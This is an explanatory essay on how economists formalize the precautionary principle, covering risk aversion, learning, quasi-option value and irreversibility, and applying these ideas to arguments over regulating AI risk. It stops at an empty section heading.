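# Economic formalizations of the precautionary principle and their fit to AI risk

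## The precautionary principle and the economics needed to formalize it

The precautionary principle is a rule for public decisions about scientifically uncertain dangers. In its best-known form, it bars governments from using a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. The idea arguably began in German environmental law in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and spread through environmental treaties in the 1980s and 1990s. Courts and legislators have since extended it to food safety, medicines and trade law, and some legal scholars now apply it to artificial intelligence.

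The rule raises a question that economists have studied since the 1970s: does incomplete knowledge justify acting earlier or more strongly, and if so, under what conditions? Common sense suggests both that people who know little about a danger should be careful and that they have a reason to wait if they will know more next year. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied the question to the precautionary principle. They called the principle "devoid of practical content" as it stood in the treaties, but found its main message clear: the prospect of scientific progress does not justify delay. Whether that message is right depends on factors the legal texts leave out.

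### What the legal texts ask for

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is one of the most influential versions of the precautionary principle. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". This rules out one justification for inaction but does not require states to act.

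France wrote its own version of the principle into the Loi Barnier, a statute of 2 February 1995. The wording, which *Les conséquences juridiques du principe de précaution* reproduces, stays close to Rio but requires damage that is serious *and* irreversible, whereas Rio's Principle 15 requires only one of the two. (Gollier, Jullien and Treich misquote Rio with the French "and".) The statute therefore excludes a flood that wrecks a town, because the town can rebuild, and the extinction of an obscure beetle, because few people would call it serious. It also asks for effective and proportionate measures at an "economically acceptable" cost. When France gave the principle constitutional rank in its Environment Charter of 2005, the drafters kept the "and" but dropped the reference to cost, as Le Quotidien du Médecin pointed out.

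The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is far longer, partly because the Commission wanted to stop governments from using precaution to disguise protectionism. Officials must first identify a potentially harmful effect and evaluate the available science as fully as they can. They may invoke the principle if they find "reasonable grounds for concern" but cannot determine how large the risk is. A minority scientific view can be enough if its holders are credible. Any measure must be proportional to the level of protection the society has chosen, and officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. A total ban may be the only possible response to some risks but excessive for others. Funding research counts as a precautionary measure, and deciding not to act sometimes does too.

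Two of the European Commission's points are close to what economists later put into their models. The first concerns learning: precautionary measures last only while the science remains inconclusive, so regulators have to keep researching and revisit the decision. The second concerns damage that builds up from today's choices. Risks carried forward into the future can be reduced only "at the time of exposure, that is to say immediately". The two points can lead to opposite recommendations.

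Even so, two honest regulators could follow the same text and reach different decisions. None of these texts gives a scale for how serious the harm must be, and the Commission calls the acceptable level of risk an "eminently political" matter. The evidence standard, "reasonable grounds for concern", could describe a one-in-ten chance of disaster or a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The texts are least clear about cost. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given goal, which leaves open how much the goal is worth, and "economically acceptable" doesn't specify what cost is acceptable.

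### Weak and strong versions

Lawyers and economists usually sort the principle into weak and strong versions. Under a weak version, uncertainty does not excuse inaction, and a government has a legal justification for restricting a suspect product. A strong version obliges the government to act, and its strictest form bars an activity until its proponents prove it safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) traces both versions through international law. The strictest form appears in the UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. In a 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, however, the International Court of Justice held that the relevance of a precautionary approach did not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

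European practice falls in between. Consumers normally have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the Commission's text. In other cases, authorities may shift the burden of proof to the producer, but only case by case.

The best-known objection to the strong version comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, quoted by Druzin and colleagues, he warned that the principle threatens to be paralyzing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because precautions carry risks too. Suppose a regulator bans a pesticide because it might cause cancer. The ban might cut harvests or push farmers towards an untested substitute. If a possible harm is enough to forbid the pesticide, it is also enough to forbid the ban,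 so the principle rejects both.

This objection defeats a rule that has no threshold and considers the risks of only one option. It is much less damaging to the weak version, and it does not apply to a rule that weighs the risks on both sides. Sunstein himself defended an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. It calls for a large margin of safety, achieved by the least costly means.

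### The principle in the argument over AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden derive a duty to regulate AI from the precautionary principle. They start from scientists' disagreement over whether AI threatens human survival. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of researchers in natural language processing thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They argue that this level of alarm meets the Rio threshold of "serious or irreversible damage" and that, under the principle, states should disregard the lack of consensus. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment, combine it with the right to life in human rights law, and conclude that states are obliged to act. They would also require developers to understand the potential harms of their systems before selling them.

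The legal step is the weakest. The European Commission declared in 2000 that precaution had become a full-fledged general principle of international law, but a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively said so. Druzin and colleagues report this dispute fairly and concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. A state that accepted the duty would still not know how strict its precautions should be.

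Critics argue that the principle slows innovation. A report by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin for the American technology-policy think tank ITIF (2019) complained that policies aimed at "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" would slow the development and adoption of AI. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer objected that almost every version of the principle treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". Some opponents would replace it with an "innovation principle", which *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes as promoting development with as little regulation as possible. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, takes the danger of irreversible harm seriously but still considers the principle inadequate. It argues that strict rules in one country may drive development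 to places with less oversight and, more fundamentally, that a principle premised on uncertainty about the risks offers little guidance on what to regulate.

The criticism that economics can best test comes from the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks disputed, so regulators should postpone rules aimed at those risks until they know more. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden reply that conclusive proof may arrive too late, and they quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who spoke for small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Both arguments depend on how soon regulators learn more, what society can still undo by then, and how much it dislikes risk. Economists can state such conditions with a small set of tools.

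### The economist's tools

**Expected utility.** Economists assign each outcome a utility, written u, which measures how much the outcome is worth to the decision-maker. They then rank actions by average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. For example, an activity might raise consumption from 100 to 110 if harmless and cut it to 20 if harmful. With a 10 percent chance of harm, average consumption is 101, so someone who cares only about average consumption goes ahead. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of consumption declines, because they value the gamble the same as a certain consumption of about 93, which is less than the 100 they already have.

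The difference comes from concave utility, which means each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the one before. With logarithmic utility, a fall in consumption from 100 to 20 lowers utility about 17 times as much as a rise from 100 to 110 increases it, although the fall is only eight times as large as the rise.

**Risk aversion and prudence.** Here u' is the value of one more unit of consumption, u'' is the rate at which that value changes, and u''' is the rate at which u'' changes. Absolute risk aversion, A = −u''/u', measures dislike of risk. Absolute prudence, P = −u'''/u'', measures how strongly future risk raises the wish to set resources aside now. Gollier and his co-authors take the prudence measure from the economist Miles Kimball.

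A third number, relative risk aversion or γ, is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. If γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra unit to a quarter. Economists often assume that γ is the same at every level of consumption c, which gives u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ln(c) when γ is 1. Then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so relative prudence, which is P times c, equals γ + 1.

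At a consumption of 100 with γ = 2, A is 0.02 and P is 0.03. A coin flip that wins or loses 10 has a variance of 100. The person would pay about 1 unit to avoid it, which is half of A times the variance. If the flip lies in the future, it increases the desire to save as much as a certain future loss of about 1.5 units would, which is half of P times the variance.

The table below shows how much γ matters. The fourth column gives the chance of harm above which the decision-maker refuses the earlier activity, which pays 110 or 20. The last column concerns a saver who earns 100 now and either 50 or 150 later, with equal odds, no interest and no discounting.

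| γ | A at 100 | P at 100 | Highest acceptable chance of harm | Amount saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 8.1% | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5.6% | 11.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2.2% | 14.8 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 18.8 |

The legal texts leave open how much evidence of harm justifies precaution, and the fourth column gives a threshold for one invented case. At γ = 4, a chance of harm of about one in 500 is enough to justify stopping the activity, without any special principle. Risk aversion alone does not imply extra saving against the uncertain income. A person with quadratic utility is risk-averse but saves nothing extra, because u''' is zero.

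All of this caution would be reasonable even if nobody learned anything more about the danger. The precautionary principle concerns cases where people do expect to learn more. Gollier and colleagues find that this expectation justifies earlier prevention only if P exceeds twice A.

**An increase in risk** spreads outcomes out without changing their average. If the saver's later income is 20 or 180 instead of 50 or 150, the average is still 100, but the saver with logarithmic utility puts aside 25.5 instead of 11.2.

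**Bayes' rule** specifies how beliefs should change with new evidence. Suppose an activity has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and a test flags 80 percent of harmful activities but also 20 percent of harmless ones. After a flag, the probability of harm is 0.8 × 0.1 divided by (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31 percent. After a clean result, it is about 2.7 percent. The test flags the activity 26 percent of the time, so the probability-weighted average of the two possible later beliefs is the original 10 percent. Better information, in the economists' sense, spreads those later beliefs further apart without changing their average. The test is useful because it can change the decision. Someone with logarithmic utility refuses the activity at 10 or 31 percent but accepts it at 2.7 percent.

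**Discounting** puts future payoffs on the same scale as present ones. The discount factor β is the weight given today to a payoff one period later. If β is 0.97 a year, a loss of 100 units of utility fifty years from now counts as about 22 today. If β is 0.99, it counts as about 60. Small differences in β can therefore determine whether preventing a distant harm justifies a present sacrifice.

**The hazard rate** is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a steady 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for fifty years is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. If a catastrophe ends all later payoffs, the hazard reduces their weight just as discounting does, and next year's payoff gets a weight of β × 0.99. But safety measures can lower a hazard rate, whereas β reflects how much people care about the future. Halving the hazard to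 0.5 percent a year cuts the chance of catastrophe over fifty years from about 40 percent to about 22 percent.

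## How economists define a precautionary policy and scientific uncertainty

Economists use the word "precaution" for at least four comparisons. A risk-averse person may take more care than a risk-neutral one, who considers only the average outcome. The same person may take more care when a risk increases. They may do less of a risky activity now because they expect better information later. Or they may take more care when the probabilities are in doubt, which economists call ambiguity.

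A person can show some of these four kinds of caution without the others. The table below gives the answers for people with different levels of relative risk aversion (γ) and for someone with quadratic utility. The first row concerns the earlier gamble that pays 110 or 20, and the second concerns the saver with an uncertain income. The third row comes from Gollier and colleagues, who model a good that may later turn out to be toxic and leave out irreversibility. In the last row, the average probability of harm stays the same.

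| Does the person take more care… | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | Quadratic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| than a risk-neutral person? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| when the risk increases? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No change |
| when they expect better information? | Yes | No change | Less care | Less care |
| when the probabilities are ambiguous? | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Someone with a γ of 2 saves more when the future is riskier, but also consumes more of the suspect good after learning that a decisive study is coming. So a proof that prudent people prepare for larger risks doesn't establish that they should consume less of the suspect good while awaiting new research. The last row never changes because expected utility uses only the average probability. A 10 percent chance that all experts agree on leads to the same choice as an average of 10 percent across experts who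 disagree. Economists who want ambiguity to affect the choice have to replace expected utility with a different decision rule.

The Rio wording is closest to the third comparison because it is about postponing measures, which makes most sense if governments expect to know more later. Gollier and colleagues therefore test whether a society that expects to learn should make "no less prevention effort" than one that does not. With a γ of 1, the two societies make the same effort. This satisfies the Rio wording, but not anyone who wants uncertainty to be a positive reason for restraint. Other versions of the principle have little to do with timing. A much-quoted statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin, is closer to the fourth comparison, as it calls for precautionary measures "even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established scientifically".

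### Prevention and precaution

In *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, Treich (2000) based his definition of precaution on timing. He started from the common formula that prevention deals with risk and precaution with uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921 by whether objective probabilities exist. The statistician Leonard Savage later objected that someone who estimates a danger at 1 percent has no reason to act differently from someone who knows it is 1 percent.

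Treich accepted Savage's point but drew the distinction differently, defining uncertainty as a risk whose perceived size will change as knowledge grows. Prevention means managing a risk at one date, with fixed probabilities. Precaution is a prudent, temporary first decision in a sequence, which the decision-maker can revise when new results arrive.

The same measure can therefore be prevention or precaution, depending on when it is adopted. A limit on asbestos dust is prevention today, but it would have been precaution around 1970, when scientists were still unsure whether asbestos caused some cancers. Treich's example is genetically modified crops. France adopted a moratorium in 1999, and in April 2000 the European Parliament voted to allow confined cultivation again, under ten-year licences that could change with the research. He treated this sequence as a sensible response to changing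 knowledge. A ban that nobody intends to revisit would not be precaution in this sense.

The definition identifies the kind of decision at issue but leaves open how strict the first step should be, because a ten-year licence, a ten-year moratorium and doing nothing for now are all provisional. Treich criticized British politicians for putting off restrictions on animal meal in cattle feed in 1986 and 1987, before the scale of mad cow disease became clear, but they too could have described their choice as temporary.

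Later surveys have loosened the definition of precaution. *Prevention and precaution* (Courbage, Rey and Treich, 2013) still called precaution "prudent and temporary", but linked it to ambiguity as well as to the arrival of information. The 2025 edition of the survey, *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025), dropped both adjectives and defined precaution as activity that responds to limited present information, which "may become more complete over time". Because of the word "may", the definition also covers dangers about which nobody learns anything more. Both surveys use "prevention" for any effort that makes a loss less likely or less severe.

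### Better information

To isolate the effect of expected learning, Gollier and colleagues imagine two economies that are identical today and differ only in the information they will receive later. They rank this information using an ordering that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951.

Suppose a product has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. Economy A has no research under way, so next year people there will still put the chance of harm at 10 percent. Economy B is running a study that raises an alarm for 95 percent of harmful products, but also for 45 percent of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises the probability of harm to 19 percent and an all-clear lowers it to 1 percent. The two results are equally likely, so the average of the later beliefs is still 10 percent. Gollier and colleagues write that "the risk is the same in each economy; only the experts differ."

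The study raises false alarms almost half the time, but it is still worth having. In economy A, the earlier decision-maker with logarithmic utility refuses the gamble of 110 or 20 and keeps their 100. In economy B, they refuse the gamble after an alarm but accept it after an all-clear, because it is then worth as much to them as a certain 108. Before they know the result, the study is worth about as much to them as a 4 percent rise in consumption.

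Blackwell's general definition uses convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards, so that spreading out the inputs raises the average output. One signal is better than another if it gives at least as high an average for *every* convex function of the later beliefs. Squaring is one such function. The average squared belief is 0.01 in economy A and 0.0181 in economy B. It would be 0.1 with a perfect study, which would move the belief to zero nine times out of ten and to 100 percent the other time.

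An expected-utility maximizer chooses the action with the highest expected utility given their beliefs, and that highest expected utility is a convex function of the beliefs. Every such person therefore does at least as well with a better signal, in Blackwell's sense, as with a worse one, whatever decision they face.

This standard is so demanding that it cannot rank many pairs of studies. Suppose a rival study moves the belief to zero one time in five and to 12.5 percent otherwise, which again averages 10 percent. A regulator who approves products only below 0.5 percent can use the rival study but not the original, while one who bans products only above 15 percent can use the original but not the rival. Neither study is better in Blackwell's sense, and theorems about "better information" do not rank economies that differ in this way.

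### Why better information counts as more uncertainty

Gollier and colleagues equate "more scientific uncertainty" with "a larger variability of beliefs", meaning future beliefs. Economy B, which has the better research, is therefore more uncertain. Many readers find this backwards, since in ordinary speech a country with a good study on the way is less uncertain than one without.

The usage makes more sense if uncertainty means how much today's estimate might change. The chance of rolling a given number on a fair ten-sided die is 10 percent, and further research won't change that. But an estimated 10 percent chance that a food additive is toxic may become 1 percent or 19 percent after next year's study. Both economies start with the same estimate, but only economy B has reason to expect its estimate to change.

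An increase in risk spreads out the outcomes themselves, whereas better information spreads out only people's later beliefs about them. Acting on those beliefs may make people's consumption more variable, depending on what they choose to do. Gollier and colleagues note that the two concepts have no strong relationship in general.

Under the learning definition, a question involves no scientific uncertainty if the regulator expects no progress on it, because that regulator is in economy A. This is awkward, since people invoke the precautionary principle for just this sort of question. *The Paradox of Precaution* (Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné, 2003) gives two possible examples of stalled research. The US Environmental Protection Agency had spent a decade assessing dioxin without getting an accurate picture of its effects, and scientists had studied radio-frequency fields since the Second World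 War without reaching a consensus on their health effects.

### Definitions that start from disagreement

Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné complain that Gollier and colleagues leave out the conflict between scientists. Their own model starts with that conflict. Scientists supply at least two scenarios, each giving a probability that some activity will move the world from its current state to a new one. The scenarios may differ in the new state, its probability, or both. At least one new state is worse than the current one.

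Under this definition, a strategy is precautionary if it makes the world more likely to stay as it is under at least two scenarios and less likely to do so under none. Preventive action, such as limiting a known contaminant, addresses one well-defined risk. Precautionary action, such as a partial phase-out, acts closer to the source of the harm and addresses several possible dangers at once. This definition therefore distinguishes precaution from prevention by breadth, whereas Treich distinguished them by time.

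They then prove that a regulator who maximizes expected utility cannot follow the rule "adopt a feasible precautionary strategy whenever scientists disagree and one scenario is bad". In an invented example, a regulator gives equal weight to two scientific camps. One sees a 10 percent chance that a new crop will do damage worth 100 units of utility, and the other sees a 60 percent chance that it will bring a benefit worth 30. Averaged across the camps, the chance of damage is 5 percent and the chance of benefit is 30 percent. A moratorium would halve both chances, which avoids an expected loss of 2.5 but gives up an expected gain of 4.5. The regulator should therefore reject the moratorium, even though the rule requires it.

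Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné call this a "logical contradiction" in the principle, which overstates the problem. The rule is based on one bad scenario, while expected utility weighs all of them, so it is unsurprising that the two sometimes conflict. Sunstein makes a closely related complaint about precautions that carry their own risks. The paper is more useful where it discusses ways to resolve the conflict.

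One option is to judge each policy by its worst scenario. In the example, the moratorium cuts the expected loss in the first camp's scenario from 10 to 5, so the regulator adopts it. This replaces expected utility with one of the rules designed for ambiguity. The other option keeps expected utility but confines the measure to scenarios that the regulator has identified as worse than the current state. A measure that halved the chance of damage without changing the benefit would be worth 2.5. The more scenarios look dangerous, the broader the measures can be, and the two economists offer this as a formal version of the legal demand for proportionality. The drawback is that the regulator has to know which scenarios are dangerous.

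Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné's *On Precautionary Policies* (2006) formalizes the rule that governments should address potential hazards right away and uses it to infer what an appropriate policy should do. Their later paper, *Economic Policy when Models Disagree* (2012), no longer puts weights on the scenarios. Its only criterion is that the value policymakers place on a remedy's projected outcomes should match what they would pay to avoid the current situation.

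Henry and Henry (2002) define a non-precautionary planner as one who maximizes expected utility but disregards "scientifically ambiguous acts", meaning options whose consequences depend on events that science cannot characterize precisely. Such a planner might build dykes against floods of known frequency but never consider a measure against a disputed pollutant. Henry and Henry show that this policy is not optimal for a wide class of public preferences. However, a planner who considers every option may still decide against the precautionary one. Tallon (2026), in *Discussion of “Formalization and applications of the precautionary principle”*, highlights that Henry and Henry define scientific knowledge independently of anyone's preferences, which separates the state of the evidence from how much the planner dislikes ambiguity.

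Martimort and Guillouet instead treat the principle as a restriction that a decision-maker accepts at the outset because they might otherwise raise their exposure too quickly later. In that setting, precaution compensates for weak commitment, so a planner who could always stick to a plan would not need it.

### Which definition suits disagreement over AI

Druzin and colleagues' case for regulating AI starts from a dispute among experts. Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné's definition is built on disagreement, and their scenarios describe this dispute well, since researchers differ both on what advanced AI might do and on how likely it is. Their precautionary strategy fits less well. Some scenarios include large benefits, and a general slowdown would delay those along with the dangers, which is the situation in which their theorem applies. They also assume that a precautionary strategy makes the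 world more likely to stay as it is, but one government's restraint may not do that if developers elsewhere carry on.

How much the disagreement matters depends on whether it will be resolved in time. Suppose half the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and the other half at 19 percent, and a regulator trusts both camps equally. If research will soon show which camp is right, the regulator is in economy B and must decide how much exposure to allow in the meantime. If nothing will resolve the disagreement in time, the regulator is in economy A. An expected-utility maximizer then treats the chance of catastrophe as 10 percent, and only a regulator who dislikes ambiguity gives the disagreement itself extra weight.

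McGinnis's proposal to postpone rules until regulators know more assumes economy B, because waiting brings no new knowledge in economy A. The learning definition is therefore the right one for testing his argument. Anyone who replies that proof may arrive too late is saying that the regulator is effectively in economy A, in which case ambiguity matters more.

The learning definition has a weakness even when applied to McGinnis's argument. As Gollier and colleagues use Blackwell's comparison, the study arrives regardless of how much of the product people consume. But some evidence about AI may come only from deploying it, in which case a regulator who reduces exposure would also reduce the information gained.

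## Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting to learn

The economic case for caution while research is under way dates from two 1974 papers. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher considered a natural area that a planner can develop but never restore. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers concluded that a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to take the irreversible step. This holds even for a risk-neutral planner, so the caution does not come from a dislike of risk.

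### A release that nobody can withdraw

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to release a new product. Release yields 10 this year and, if the product is harmless, another 10 next year. But the product has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, in which case next year's payoff is −60. The regulator is risk-neutral and does not discount.

Next year's average payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60, or −4. An irreversible release is therefore worth 6 in total, and never releasing is worth 0. A regulator who will learn nothing more should release the product.

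Now suppose a study will settle the question before next year. Waiting gives up this year's 10, but the regulator can then release the product only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. This makes waiting better than releasing immediately, because release is irreversible and the regulator could not act on the study's result afterward. If the regulator could withdraw the product after bad news, releasing it immediately would be worth 10 + 8 = 18, and there would be no reason to wait.

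| | Nothing learned | Full learning |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, withdrawal impossible | 6 | 6 |
| Release now, withdrawal possible | 10 | 18 |
| Wait a year | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is the best choice only when the regulator expects to learn and cannot withdraw the product. Neither condition is enough without the other.

With full learning, waiting gives up this year's payoff of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 12 (a 20 percent chance of losing 60). The good outcome next year doesn't affect the comparison, because the regulator gets it either way. If this year's payoff were 13, the regulator should release the product immediately, even though release is irreversible and the study is on its way. Arrow and Fisher accepted this. In their account, irreversibility lowers a project's benefits, and the planner still has to weigh those benefits against the costs.

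The result also depends on the study's accuracy. If the study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, for harmful and harmless products alike, waiting is worth only 4 and the regulator should release now. Waiting is worthwhile only if the study is right more than 90 percent of the time. Even with a perfect study, an impatient regulator with a discount factor (β) below about 0.83 should release immediately.

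Irreversibility is a matter of degree. If the regulator can remove the product before it does its damage, releasing now is still the better choice as long as removal costs less than 50.

### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher coined the term quasi-option value for the correction a planner has to make for future learning. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define it as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without learning. In the release example, it is 8 − 0 = 8.

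A planner who replaces next year's uncertain payoff with its average of −4 values release at 6 and waiting at 0, and so releases the product. A notional tax of 8 on release would correct this mistake by cutting the value of release to −2. Henry proved that planners who use averages in this way take irreversible steps too often. The error always favors acting because information can raise the value of waiting but cannot change the value of a step that leaves nothing more to decide.

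The economist A. M. Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of waiting. In the example, the net benefit is 8 − 6 = 2. If this year's payoff were 13, the net benefit would be −1, but the quasi-option value would still be 8. They agree with Freeman that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and then add it to a cost-benefit analysis. Calculating it requires an analysis that already includes the later decision, so a regulator cannot look up a standard premium for precaution.

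Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If information comes only from development, the case for some development is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where companies have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is commercial. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the land.

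Even when the information can come only from development, a small trial may be enough to get it. Suppose an irreversible release of 5 percent of the product would reveal whether it is harmful. A regulator who ran this trial and held back the rest would get 7.9, compared with 6 from a full release.

### Epstein's condition

Most real decisions are about how much to do rather than whether to do it. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found a general condition for such cases. It concerns the marginal future value of today's choice, which is how much one more unit of exposure today raises or lowers the value of everything that follows.

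In the notation of Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, a is today's choice, b is the later choice, x is the unknown state of the world and p(x) is the probability of each state. The best that the decision-maker can expect, given beliefs p, is

j(a, p) = max over b of Σ p(x) U(x, a, b).

The marginal future value, j_a, is the slope of j with respect to a. Better information lowers the best choice of a if j_a is concave in the beliefs and raises it if j_a is convex. If j_a is neither, some improvements in information raise the best choice and others lower it.

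This follows from Blackwell's definition. If j_a is concave, the wider spread of later beliefs lowers the average future value of an extra unit of exposure but does not change that unit's immediate benefit.

In the release example, suppose the regulator can release any share of the product, and let q be the chance of harm. Next year's payoff from a full release is 10 − 70q, which is positive if q is below one in seven. Below that level, the regulator will want a full release next year anyway, so releasing an extra share today makes no difference to next year's payoff. Above it, the extra share is a mistake that the regulator cannot undo. The marginal future value of releasing more today is therefore the lower of zero and 10 − 70q, which is concave in q.

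At today's 20 percent probability of harm, the marginal future value is −4 without learning. With full learning, it is zero in the harmless case and −60 in the harmful one, an average of −12. Adding this year's value of 10 gives 6 without learning and −2 with it, so the prospect of learning moves the regulator from releasing everything to releasing nothing. If withdrawal were free, the marginal future value would be zero at every belief, and learning would not affect today's decision.

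In Epstein's own example, a planner can turn farmland into highways but not back. The more the planner expects to learn about the future value of farms and roads, the less land they should pave now. But a study should change how much they pave now only if some of its possible results, but not all, would make them regret paving so much. Similarly, a study of the product that is right 55 percent of the time gives no reason to wait, because the chance of harm stays above one in seven whatever the result.

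### Why the condition often gives no answer

The choice between highways and farms is an easy case because paving today affects later welfare only by limiting the planner's options. In many problems, today's choice also affects later welfare directly, as when a toxic substance accumulates. The marginal future value then depends on beliefs in two ways. Beliefs determine the weight on each outcome, which adds no curvature to this function, and they change the best later choice, which can curve it in either direction.

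Epstein's savings example shows how this can happen. A person divides their wealth across three periods and will learn something about investment returns before the second. Consumption today is irreversible, since nobody can save money they have already spent. Yet the prospect of better information reduces consumption today only if relative risk aversion (γ) is below 1. It has no effect when γ is 1 and increases consumption today when γ is above 1.

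Future information gives a person a reason to save more now, because they will be able to invest the savings better. It also makes them better off later, which is a reason to spend more now. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that the advice to preserve flexibility has "a weak economic basis" once effects like these are included. Learning also makes riskier choices possible later, and Gollier and colleagues treat the response to those choices as a separate precautionary effect that does not require irreversibility.

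Salanié and Treich find that the effect of learning has a clear direction only for a special class of payoff functions. Even in problems like Arrow and Fisher's, they argue, the clear result depends on assuming that reversal is either free or impossible. In their forest example, the planner pays a smoothly rising adjustment cost instead of facing a strict ban on replanting. Whether learning then favours cutting fewer trees depends on the third derivatives of the cost function. A regulator is unlikely to know these, since they describe how quickly the slope of marginal cost changes.

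### Cases in which learning favours less restraint

*On the Irreversibility Effect* (Freixas and Laffont, 1984) gives a numerical example in which a planner who expects to learn keeps less of a resource than one who does not, even though what they give up can never be replaced. As detailed in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), the later benefit is equally likely to rise steadily with the amount kept or to rise and fall in waves, with equal peaks at about 3.1 and 9.4 units. Keeping more than about 7.9 units reduces today's benefit.

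A planner who will learn the pattern keeps 7.9 units, because they can cut back to the peak at 3.1 if the benefit turns out wavy. A planner who will learn nothing keeps about 8.9 units, to get closer to the peak at 9.4. Narain and colleagues object that most plausible benefits are not like this, which seems fair.

Climate change is a more serious counterexample. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. As an invented example, suppose emitting an amount e brings a benefit of 10e − e²/2 in each of two periods. In the second period, the accumulated emissions turn out to be harmless or harmful with equal probability. If they are harmful, the damage is twice the square of the total.

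| | Emissions now | Later, if harmless | Later, if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Full learning, removal impossible | 3.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Full learning, removal possible | 4.3 | 10 | −1.4 |

Irreversibility makes the planner more careful, since a planner who expects to learn emits 3.3 now if they cannot remove emissions later and 4.3 if they can. But both figures are higher than the 2 that a planner emits when they expect to learn nothing. The planner who learns can stop emitting after bad news, so total emissions in the harmful case are 3.3 instead of 4, and each unit emitted today does less additional damage.

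Realistic parameters may give the same result. In the working-paper version of their study, Ulph and Ulph adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information lowered the optimal level of abatement now. But this result does not hold for stock pollutants in general. Salanié and Treich confirm that learning raises early emissions when benefits and damages are quadratic, as in the table, but find that certain square-root functions reverse the effect.

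Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, pointed out that precaution itself may be irreversible. Society may want to emit less today because it cannot remove the pollution later. But it may also want to buy less pollution-control equipment today, because if it later learns that the damage is low, it cannot instantly get rid of the equipment it no longer needs.

Suppose a filter costs 6 and has no resale value. There is a 20 percent chance that the pollution it would prevent does damage of 20 a year for two years, and otherwise the pollution does none. The pollution does not accumulate. Installing the filter now saves an expected 8, for a net gain of 2. If a study will settle the question after the first year, waiting and installing the filter only if the pollution is harmful is worth 0.2 × (20 − 6) = 2.8. The regulator should therefore delay the precaution,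 for the same reason that the earlier regulator delayed the release. If the supplier would buy the filter back at full price, installing it now would be worth 6.8 and there would be no reason to wait.

Economists disagree about how much these cases matter. Narain and colleagues think the irreversibility effect holds widely and that its genuine failures are special cases, probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a useful test: the effect holds if information is worth more to a decision-maker who has kept more flexibility. In the release example, information is worth 8 to a regulator who waits and nothing to one who has made an irreversible release. If withdrawal is free, information is worth 8 to both, so it gives no reason to wait.

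The same paper finds that the effect fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods, which in the standard utility function means a high γ. Many economists use values above 1, so this is not a rare exception. Salanié and Treich's conclusion that ambiguity is the rule seems more accurate for choices about how much exposure to allow. For an all-or-nothing choice between an irreversible step and waiting, the original argument still holds, and Epstein proves it for any utility function.

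Henry later doubted that learning was central to precaution. In *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* (2002), he and Marc Henry argued that the crucial concept was uncertainty itself rather than its resolution over time.

### Which side is harder to undo

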